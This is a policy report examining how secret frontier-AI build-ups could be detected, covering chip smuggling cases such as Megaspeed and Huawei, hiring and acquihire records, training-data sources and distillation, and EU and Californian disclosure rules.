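US officials became suspicious in 2024. The Commerce Department opened an investigation after its monitoring detected possible diversion, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In September a US export-control official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia. An Arabic retelling of the Times investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, says the Americans worried that Nvidia hardware still in its original boxes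 could be shipped elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

The Times reports that US officials then took their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia, but Singapore's home affairs ministry says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed nine months later, on 24 June 2025, when US agents inspected the company in Singapore. Singapore had been running its own investigation since February. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports the ministry's account and its complaint that the American server supplier Supermicro had offered only "limited cooperation". Singapore asked US authorities several times for help with the supplier and says it has received little.

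In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. None of this was public. The Times published its first investigation in October 2025, more than a year after the Malaysian visit. That December, Tom's Hardware described a Bloomberg report on the gap between the hardware Megaspeed imported and the data-centre capacity it declared. The aggregator Crypto News Navigator reports imports of at least $4.6 billion and 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records.

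The no-sell list did not stop deliveries. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware between October 2025 and February 2026, after the block, according to shipping records obtained by the Times and cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. The records listed most of the hardware as containing Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. Nvidia has not explained the deliveries. NDTV quotes the company as saying it refuses approval "if one of our OEM customers identifies the company for any planned shipment." An OEM here is a server maker, so this practice leaves room for sales in which the server maker doesn't name the final buyer.

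The two US departments published their joint statement on 17 November 2026 without announcing any charges. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to its Entity List, which means they need a licence to buy American technology. Commerce can list a company based on a judgement about risk, without proof of smuggling. It cited a "significant risk" of involvement by Apex, according to Hindustan Times, and Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

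Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the first week of December. He said on 1 December that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, in remarks for a public Senate hearing, he said he wanted to "get to the bottom of this", The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang vows to ‘get to the bottom’ of chip diversion* reports. At that hearing he conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. He also testified that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after Nvidia was obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Lawmakers said the general counsel, in private testimony, had contradicted parts of Huang's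 account, WBJB's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports.

The evidence for diversion is suggestive but incomplete:

- In Indonesia, police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found empty server racks without their chips, according to NDTV. The chips could have gone to China or to another of the company's sites.
- In Malaysia, months of investigation have not established that hardware left the country, and the prime minister has said there is no evidence that it did. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* adds that Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its chips but has not said how many it owns.
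- In Singapore, police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence of false declarations by Alice Huang, the company's former head (no relation to Jensen Huang). They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.
- In Shanghai, Bloomberg traced 22 servers with restricted H800 chips to a company Alice Huang had founded. Another Singapore firm, Aperia, had bought them from Dell, and nobody has explained publicly how they reached China. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* reports that Bloomberg checked the serial numbers with someone familiar with the sale. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

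Company documents record $13.3 billion of deals with Apex and others. According to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, the documents do not identify who used the computing capacity or show that any hardware went to China.

Whether the chips crossed the border may matter less than it seems for the risk of a capability jump. Even if all 136,000 of Megaspeed's chips stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia, Chinese developers could have lawfully rented them until the rule changed. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take 150,000 H100s, only slightly more than that total, although Megaspeed's chips were probably spread over several sites and customers. The same imports could be a confidential build-up or a concealed one, depending on what happened to the chips.

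### DeepSeek and Huawei

The evidence against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model surprised the industry in January 2025, is thinner than the number of accusations suggests. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers in 2023 and 2024 about who would receive the machines. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister said he did not know whether they stayed there because "We have no visibility beyond our borders" (CNA, *Probe on Nvidia exports*). Lok noted at the time, in *Servers used in Singapore fraud case may contain Nvidia chips, minister says*, that CNA said it understood the chips were for DeepSeek but did not identify its source.

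US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that DeepSeek had evaded export controls to build R1, according to Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies to get around the rules, a claim that Liberal.gr's *Γερουσιαστές των ΗΠΑ προειδοποιούν τον CEO της Nvidia για το επικείμενο ταξίδι* repeats. Neither account traces a particular chip to DeepSeek, and the senior official alleged only an attempt.

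DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until late 2023. Nvidia says its review indicated that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s. A cluster of that size would draw less than 3 MW, so if DeepSeek had a second one, satellite images would be unlikely to reveal it.

Huawei's case is better documented and involves a different kind of purchase. Huawei designs its own AI chips, but since 2020 US rules have barred foreign factories that rely on American technology from making advanced chips for it. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the main processor in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC notified the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied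 any business relationship with Huawei, and Huawei said TSMC had made nothing for it since the 2020 rule took effect.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Allen, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites government officials who said that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two of them, so the stockpile could yield about a million chips before losses in assembly. Even if a quarter failed and the rest ran at half the speed of an H100, the working chips would be more than enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 100 days. Huawei would still need memory, networking equipment and software that worked well at that scale. An inventory of Nvidia's exports would have missed the whole stockpile, because Nvidia neither made nor sold the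 processors.

### How many chips were diverted

Estimates of the number of smuggled AI chips vary widely. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They inferred this from reported cases and other indirect evidence because nobody counts smuggled chips. According to the Arabic retelling of the Times report, experts consulted by the newspaper attributed perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips to smuggling networks.

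Prosecutions give a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled. According to the joint US statement, reported by Business Today, 17 defendants in six investigations are accused in connection with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. At $40,000 to $70,000 per chip (the upper figure is roughly what Aolani was to pay), $2 billion would buy 29,000 to 50,000 chips. In one of the larger cases, brought in March 2026, prosecutors accuse three people tied to Super Micro of diverting $510 million of servers, or 7,000 to 13,000 chips at the same prices. Singapore's charges over Aperia cover another 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips if each contained the usual eight. These are allegations about shipments over several years, and Singapore has not shown where its servers ended up, but they make the bottom of the CNAS range look low.

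Comparing a buyer's imports with the capacity of its data centres, as Bloomberg did for Megaspeed, tends to overstate smuggling, because the missing chips may be in storage, awaiting installation or at an undeclared site in the same country. Bloomberg also traced servers in Shanghai by serial number, and these probably contain 176 chips. Published physical evidence of this kind covers only a tiny fraction of the chips suspected of being smuggled.

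CNAS's median is nearly five times the 29,000 H100s needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Its lower bound of 10,000 would almost be enough if the run took nine months. Both comparisons assume H100-class chips held by one buyer, whereas smuggled chips reach many buyers and some are older models. China could also get American chips legally, and a change in licensing could supply more of them in a year than smugglers have. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, although none had shipped by then. Nvidia later said that it had halted shipments of the H200, the chip at the centre of that policy.

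### How long discovery took

| Case | Chips changed hands | Public learned | Lag | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Aolani (lawful rental) | Planned in 2026 | March 2026 | None | People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal |
| Megaspeed's purchases | From 2023 | October 2025 | Up to about two years | Commerce Department monitoring in 2024; The New York Times told the public |
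| Deliveries after Nvidia's block | October 2025 to February 2026 | December 2026 | 9 to 14 months | The New York Times, from shipping records |
| Servers in the Singapore fraud case | 2023 and 2024 | February 2025 | Over a year for the earliest | An anonymous tipster |
| H800 servers in Shanghai | By February 2025 | November 2026 | At least 21 months | Bloomberg, from filings and serial numbers |
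| Huawei's TSMC processors | Before October 2024 | October 2024 | Unknown, probably many months | TechInsights, by taking a chip apart |

The date given for the Shanghai servers is the latest possible, because Dell stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025. In the concealed or suspected cases with known dates, the public typically learned about the chips a year or two after the first ones changed hands. A developer with Megaspeed's chips could have finished several 100-day training runs before the first newspaper report.

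Governments sometimes knew before the public did. The Commerce Department suspected Megaspeed in 2024, perhaps within months of its biggest orders, but two years later it still had not announced a charge. This was partly because the records were split among countries. Singapore had the declarations, Malaysia had the import records, and the suppliers' files were in the United States. Singapore also doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its police were looking for fraud against server suppliers, while US officials were interested in suspected export-control violations.

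Paperwork filed for other reasons helped reveal AI build-ups. Customs and shipping records showed the scale of Megaspeed's imports and the deliveries after the block, and the Shanghai company's submissions to Chinese authorities helped Bloomberg find the servers. These documents became evidence once a reporter or an official had a name to search for. In Singapore's fraud case, the name came from a tip-off.

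The table probably makes discovery look faster and more reliable than it is, because it can include only build-ups that somebody found. It also over-represents companies that bought openly from well-known suppliers and left invoices behind. A buyer who slowly accumulated chips in small lots, or a state with its own chip factories, might have left much less for a journalist to find.

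## Quiet hiring and data collection

The few people who know how to use AI chips leave a different trail from the invoices and customs records that chips leave. Scher cites estimates of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI, ranging from thousands (the technical staff of the leading companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company). He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

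One project needs only a tiny fraction of the field. Eiso Kant, chief executive of the start-up Poolside, said in summer 2026 that "Less than 70 people built this model" and that the whole effort involved fewer than 115 engineers and researchers (The Next Web, *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*). Seventy people would be about 0.2% of a field of 30,000, far too few to show up in labour statistics.

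Unlike a shipment of chips, researchers' job changes can still hint at a project's purpose, because the field is small enough for its members to know one another and their skills are specialised. If ten reinforcement learning experts leave different employers in the same quarter and none names a new one, their former colleagues will notice and can guess what the new team is for.

But a team without chips can't do much. Poolside told its investors that it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It didn't close the round in time and lost the cluster. Poolside thought 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips would have been enough to train a model that rivaled the frontier. That is roughly the number needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. An observer who had followed only Poolside's hiring would have overestimated what it could do.

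Almost no law requires a developer to report whom it hires, so a quiet team is nearly always confidential.

### Teams with no product

Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues, is the best-known example of a company that hires researchers and sells nothing. It announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would release nothing before then. By spring 2025 it had about 20 employees, and investors valued it at $32 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that it discouraged staff from naming it on LinkedIn and had job candidates leave their phones in a signal-blocking container. The public knew who had founded the company and how much money it had raised, but almost nothing about its research. Google announced that it would sell the company access to its TPU chips.

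Reporters can also discover a company before it announces itself. Elon Musk registered X.AI in Nevada in March 2023, and reporters found the registration about five weeks later. That was about three months before he introduced the company and its founding team, and more than six months before its first model, Grok. This was unusually early warning, but reporters were looking because Musk is famous. A registration in the name of an unknown lawyer would probably have gone unnoticed.

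Paid leave delays the news further, because an employer can keep paying a departing researcher for months on condition that they don't join a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind did this with some staff in Britain for up to a year. During that time the researcher may have accepted another job without any public record of it, so a new team can be largely recruited before outsiders see anyone join. California, where many leading AI companies are based, doesn't enforce noncompete clauses, so outsiders tend to learn of moves there sooner.

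A state has less need for these methods because it can reassign people from universities and defence laboratories without advertising a post or registering a company.

### Deals that are not mergers

A large company that wants a whole team can pay a start-up for a licence to its technology and hire most of its staff. The start-up survives as a legal entity, and its investors get their money back. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024. It paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Three months later, Adept's founders and about 66% of its employees went to Amazon. The sums have since grown. The National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* reports that Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence from the coding start-up Windsurf and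 hired its chief executive and several researchers. *How Groq-Nvidia Suit Tests Venture Capital Exit Math* (Dubin, 2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed $17 billion for the technology and some of the staff of the chip designer Groq. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a licence and offered jobs to 109 of its people.

The US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they complete a merger above a certain size. Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) gives the threshold as $133.9 million. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) explains that the duty applies to acquisitions of "assets or stock". Companies argue that they acquire neither when they hire a start-up's staff and take a non-exclusive licence, which the start-up can also grant to others.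 If they are right, they do not have to report even a $17 billion deal structured this way.

David Wong, a legal scholar whose argument the National Law Review summarises, disagrees. He contends that a start-up's people may be its most valuable asset, so a company that hires the core team has acquired assets under US merger law even if the start-up keeps operating. Regulators would find this argument hard to apply because merger law usually requires a change of control. A non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control, and employees remain free to leave.

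US officials have grown more suspicious of acquihires. An FTC commissioner said in January 2026 that the agency could examine these deals even if nobody had filed a premerger notification. *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in March the agency's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting. The same month, the FTC asked in its *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) whether the rules should be changed to cover them. In June the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the agency had "gotten better about finding out about them early" but was still studying whether its powers were sufficient. By November it was reviewing the comments and had proposed no new rule, according to Mogin Law's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*.

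The Justice Department has gone further in one case, according to a New York Times report cited in The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Officials opened an inquiry soon after Nvidia announced the deal and later sent the company a formal request for information. They could seek fines but are unlikely to undo the deal. Mogin Law describes the largest penalty yet for failing to file, which was $12 million in a medical-device case. That is less than a thousandth of what Nvidia disclosed for Groq, so a fine of that size would do little to discourage companies from skipping the filing.

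Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has decided that such a deal can count as a merger. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* (2024) found that, by hiring almost all of Inflection's team and obtaining the licence, Microsoft had in substance taken over Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. The CMA added that a team with relevant know-how might be enough by itself, "even without further assets". It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few users and was not an important competitor. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the formal inquiry began almost four months after Microsoft announced the hiring and ended in early September.

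The British precedent would help less with a team that has no product. The CMA had jurisdiction over Inflection because the two companies' chatbots together had more than 25% of UK web visits, and such a team would have no share to add. But a test introduced in 2025 can cover a dominant company's purchase of a start-up with no sales, if the start-up has some connection with the UK. Even so, companies don't have to notify the CMA of most mergers.

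Even a perfect merger rule would give limited early warning of a capability jump. Buyers usually announce these deals themselves, as Microsoft did. A US filing would add internal documents about the buyer's plans, but filings are confidential by law, and the officials who read them are looking for harm to competition, so they might see a plan for a much more capable model and have no reason to pass it on. A merger rule also wouldn't catch a company that hired the same 109 people one at a time.

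### What hiring records show

Outsiders can piece together some of a developer's hiring from public sources, each with its own delay and blind spots.

| Record | What it can show | Usual delay | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US visa labour filings | Employer, job title, workplace and wage | Several months | Leave out citizens and permanent residents; a filing is not a hire |
| UK company accounts | Average number of employees | 9 to 21 months | Don't separate researchers from other staff |
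| Professional profiles | Names, employers and past work | Days to over a year | People can leave out a job or describe it vaguely |
| Job advertisements | Skills and locations sought | None | Employers approach the best candidates directly |
| Travel restrictions | Whom a government considers valuable | Depends on the press | Governments restrict travel for many reasons |
| Fall in publication | Subjects researchers no longer discuss | Months to years | Commercial secrecy |

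The visa filings are the most detailed source. To employ a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa, an American company must file a form with the Labor Department that states the job, location and pay, and the department publishes the data every quarter. Business Insider used these forms in 2025 to report that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was paying technical staff base salaries of $450,000 to $500,000 before it had released a product. Salaries that high are a good sign that a small company is doing serious AI research.

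The number of visa filings is a poor estimate of headcount. An employer may file for someone who never arrives, or file again when an employee moves to another city. Job titles such as "member of technical staff" also reveal little about the work. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions, so a fall in filings since then may have nothing to do with secrecy.

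UK accounts cover everyone on the payroll but are published late. A private company has nine months after the end of its financial year to file, so a team hired at the start of that year may not show up in the accounts until 21 months later. A group with several companies can also employ its researchers through one that nobody thinks to look up.

Searching professional profiles is a quicker way to track hiring, and it works best where people want others to know about their jobs. Most American researchers do, because it helps them get their next job. Chinese researchers seldom use LinkedIn, which closed its Chinese service in 2023, so profile searches will undercount the teams that American officials most want to find.

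Travel restrictions are an ambiguous sign of a secret AI project. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. These measures would fit a secret project, but also a government worried about foreign recruiters or the arrest of its citizens abroad. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. That dispute was about who would own a company with a well-known product.

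These records are more useful together than separately because they fail for different reasons. A burst of visa filings for highly paid staff at an unknown company is weak evidence of a build-up. The evidence is much stronger if three well-known researchers have also left their jobs without naming a new employer and a nearby data centre has a tenant nobody can identify.

### The silence of the physics journals

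The classic example of inferring secret work from missing publications comes from the Second World War. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. In early 1942, while stationed near Voronezh as an air force lieutenant, he visited the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response. American and British work on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, along with the names of the physicists who used to write about it. It was unlikely that they had all lost interest in such an exciting subject, so he concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb.

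Flyorov was right. American physicists had been withholding fission papers since 1940, at first by voluntary agreement with journal editors. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942, and the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume that September. How much his letter contributed is disputed, because Soviet spies had obtained British plans for a bomb in 1941.

The inference worked because fission physicists normally published their work, so they were very unlikely to go silent unless something had changed. But much of today's frontier AI research is commercial and would be secret anyway. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, data or training compute. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some strategically important papers by six months.

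When a group stops publishing, the strength of that evidence for a secret project depends on how often groups without one also stop. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a group has a secret project, and that 90% of groups with one stop publishing. If only 5% of other groups stop, the observer's estimate rises from 5% to about 49% when the group stops. If 60% of other groups stop for commercial reasons, the estimate rises only to about 7%.

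Silence is therefore more informative from some groups than from others. DeepSeek has published detailed reports on its methods, so a sudden stop would mean more than continued reticence from OpenAI. The same is true of a university department whose members all stop writing about one technique at the same time. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency collects and analyses scientific literature to help verify that states are not diverting nuclear material, and he thinks the practice would adapt easily to AI. It would catch people who keep publishing despite a ban more easily than people who have stopped publishing.

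### Proposals to monitor researchers

If so few people can advance the frontier, a government could try to watch them. Scher considers this as part of an international agreement banning some AI research, which would be much more drastic than any disclosure law now in force. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring in financial records. Inspectors could interview researchers about their recent work, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country overseeing to prevent misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective.

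Scher suggests closer supervision of organisations with the relevant expertise, including monitoring software on work devices and, for the most sensitive work, secure rooms without personal phones. Inspectors could borrow methods that companies use to catch employees with a secret second job, such as comparing door records with network activity. Undercover officers could pose as recruiters for an illegal project to see who accepts. He also includes lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

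A legal ban would presumably leave fewer people to watch, but those who continued the research would have the most reason to hide. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level because most people and investors obey the law, though he calls the figure speculative.

One objection is that these measures would invade the privacy of thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Scher himself warns that without safeguards governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A register of AI researchers, with their employers and movements, would also help a foreign intelligence service recruit or threaten them.

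Holders of US security clearances already report their foreign travel and contacts, and supporters can cite this as a precedent. But clearance holders agreed to report in return for access to secrets, and researchers at start-ups and universities have made no such agreement. A duty to report each change of job could make employers wary of hiring people on the register, and some researchers would leave the field or the country to avoid the duty. If the authority depended on researchers' goodwill for tips, losing that goodwill could leave it with less information than before.

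False alarms are a harder problem because innocent researchers would far outnumber guilty ones. If a government screened 30,000 researchers for signs of secret work, using a method that caught every guilty person and wrongly flagged only 1% of the innocent, it would flag about 300 innocent people. If there were a secret team of 70, fewer than one in five of those flagged would belong to it, and if there were no secret team, everyone flagged would be innocent. Real methods would be much less accurate. Investigators could follow up 370 names, but each inquiry would burden the person investigated, even if it cleared them.

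Any system that treated a Chinese AI researcher's change of job as a warning sign could repeat the harm done by the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. The initiative was meant to counter espionage, but it also led to charges against academics over undisclosed links with Chinese institutions, and several of the cases collapsed. The department charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Critics argued that the programme had singled out scientists of Chinese descent and driven some of them away from American universities.

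For ordinary early notice, asking companies would be less intrusive than asking individuals. Developers above a compute threshold could confidentially report how many people work on model development, without naming them. These reports would reveal rapid expansion at a known company but would not help find unknown companies.

### Agents instead of staff

All of these methods assume that a more ambitious project needs more people, which is becoming less true. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and that about 30,000 agents were at work at a time. Agents don't show up in visa records, LinkedIn profiles or moves between companies. If agents allowed 20 people to do what took Poolside 70, the new team would be no larger than Safe Superintelligence was in 2025.

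Anthropic measured its own work and used its own models to rate it, so it could easily make a flattering error that outsiders would struggle to find. "Leads" also covers work that people supervise, so 26% does not mean that a quarter of the research happened without human involvement, or that Anthropic could dismiss a quarter of its researchers. The 30,000 agents are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers, since many may be doing small tasks such as running a test. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months seems too large for the choice of rating method alone to explain.

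Scher points out that until AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project needs both experts and compute, and afterwards it needs only compute. Observers who can now look for signs of both would then have only compute to look for. A project with fewer people would also have fewer potential informants.

On the other hand, the agents run on chips, so a company that replaces hiring with inference uses more electricity and computing time, both of which a cloud provider or a power company can measure. Scher adds that people object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of employees. An authority could ask for a log of what a developer's agents did without reading anyone's private messages. But it would depend on the developer to supply the log, and proposed duties to report the use of AI in AI research would face the same problem.

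A stable headcount at an established laboratory may soon be no evidence that its progress is steady. Hiring at a newcomer should remain informative for longer, because a newcomer needs people to design the first experiments, negotiate for chips and get a large cluster working, and it doesn't yet have a strong model of its own to help. It could rent one from a competitor, but the competitor would then have a record of the work.

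### Where the data comes from

Data is the easiest input to gather unnoticed, because it takes up almost no space and the buyer can copy it. Developers take much of it from the public web. The rest comes mainly from four sources, which differ in how much an outsider might find out.

*Licensed data* involves a contract with a publisher or other owner. The public tends to learn of these deals from the seller, which often wants its investors to know about the income. Reddit said in its 2024 listing documents that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million. A privately held seller has no such reason to disclose a deal, and the buyer can ask for confidentiality.

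A developer can also buy material without a licence. In 2024 Anthropic began buying millions of printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning them. According to court documents reported by The Washington Post in January 2026, the company wrote in an internal plan that it did not want the project to be known. The booksellers and scanning contractors knew about their part of it. The public learned of it incidentally in June 2025, more than a year after it began, when a judge described the scanning in his ruling on a lawsuit that authors had brought over the company's use of pirated books. He held that training on the purchased books was lawful.

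*Training environments* are simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning, such as a copy of an online shop or a software project with a bug to fix. Each includes an automatic check of whether the model succeeded. Developers buy many of them from specialist firms, which pay programmers, lawyers and doctors to write the tasks. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. These purchases could be unusually good evidence of a developer's goals. A large order for tasks in chip design or hacking, for example, would suggest that the developer wanted a model that was good at them.

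AI developers seem to think that a competitor could learn their research plans from a data supplier. In June 2025 Meta hired the leaders of the data supplier Scale AI and took a large minority stake in it, one of the deals that the US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) want the antitrust agencies to review. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because it feared that Meta would learn what it was researching. If a supplier's records could reveal that to a competitor, they could also inform a regulator, but no regulator routinely collects them.

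*Synthetic data* leaves no record outside the company that makes it, because there is no seller and the extra computing looks like any other inference. As models improve, synthetic data should replace some other data sources, so there will be fewer purchases to trace.

*Copied outputs* are answers that a developer collects by sending another company's model millions of questions, then uses to train its own model. This method is called distillation. Companies commonly and lawfully distill their own models, but most providers' terms forbid customers to use distillation to build competing ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

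Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses, account details and information from other firms. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. In the best-known reply, Elon Musk, a competitor, wrote that Anthropic had itself stolen training data on a massive scale. Anthropic had already agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. The settlement may weaken its moral position, but is irrelevant to whether the accounts existed.

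The amounts attributed to the three companies differ so much that treating them as one campaign is misleading. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (word fragments), DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which it trained V3. A small set of good answers can matter more than its size suggests late in training, but it is hard to see how this one could account for much of DeepSeek's progress. MiniMax's total would be about 26 billion tokens, which could plausibly make a difference.

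Anthropic also said that it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If the attribution is correct, this is a rare case of an outsider observing a build-up as it happened and seeing which abilities the developer wanted. Anthropic was a competitor with no duty to tell anyone and an interest in tighter restrictions on Chinese developers. A developer that copies a model more slowly, or copies one with downloadable weights, leaves no such record with the model's owner.

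### What data disclosure laws reveal

The European Union's AI Act is one of two laws that now require developers to publish information about their training data. Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks for the main public datasets, the most heavily used web domains and whether the provider licensed data from rights holders. It also asks about synthetic data and the models that produced it, including the provider's own unreleased models. A reader might therefore learn from the summary that an earlier internal model had existed.

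The summary gives little idea of scale. For text, a provider only has to choose one of three ranges: under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle range could describe the training data for a student's project or for a model not far short of DeepSeek's V3. The provider also doesn't have to name the publishers it has paid.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a similar summary for generative AI systems they offer to the public. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them and whether it used synthetic data. The developer must also state when it collected the data and when it first used each dataset. Those dates could later help an investigator work out how long a build-up lasted. Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that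 it forced companies to give away trade secrets, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

Some false statements in a summary would be easier to detect than others. A website's owner can compare the list of domains with the site's crawler logs, and authors can test whether a model reproduces their books. Outsiders cannot easily check statements about synthetic data or privately purchased environments, the sources most likely to matter for a sudden advance in coding or research.

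Both laws were written mainly for copyright owners and consumers. The European law requires a provider to publish its summary when it places a model on the market, and the Californian law requires a developer to do so before it makes a system available to the public. While a company uses a model only for its own research, neither law requires it to disclose anything about the data.

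## What disclosure laws require, and at what point

The European Union and three American states also have disclosure laws for the most capable models, which apply at an earlier stage than the laws on training data. Under the EU law, a developer may have to give notice before training starts. None of these laws requires developers to report chip purchases, and the one American scheme that would have required this collapsed in January 2025.

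### Europe's two-week notice

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The two weeks can start before the model meets the threshold because, according to the Act's preamble, developers set compute aside before a large training run and so know roughly how much they will use.

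Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main run begins, either with the formula given earlier or from the size of the model and its training data. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material) and for generating synthetic data. Another company that later modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

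A cluster that can complete 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days is too small for satellite searches to find reliably. The Commission is therefore entitled to notification of projects that satellites could miss, but it depends on developers to report them.

Article 52 requires the notice to include only the information that shows the model meets the threshold. The developer doesn't have to disclose where the chips are, how many more it has ordered, or what it expects the model to be able to do.

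A developer that plans to keep a model to itself may not have to send even that notice. The Act imposes these duties on "providers", who develop a model and place it on the European market, and Article 2 excludes research and development before that point. It makes sense to read the Act as still requiring notice from any developer that intends to sell in Europe, as soon as it plans a large enough run. Otherwise the early start in Article 52 would be pointless, because a model still in training is not on the market. But this reading excuses a developer that intends to use the model only for its own research, and outsiders can't check what it intends. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government's secret project would fall outside it.

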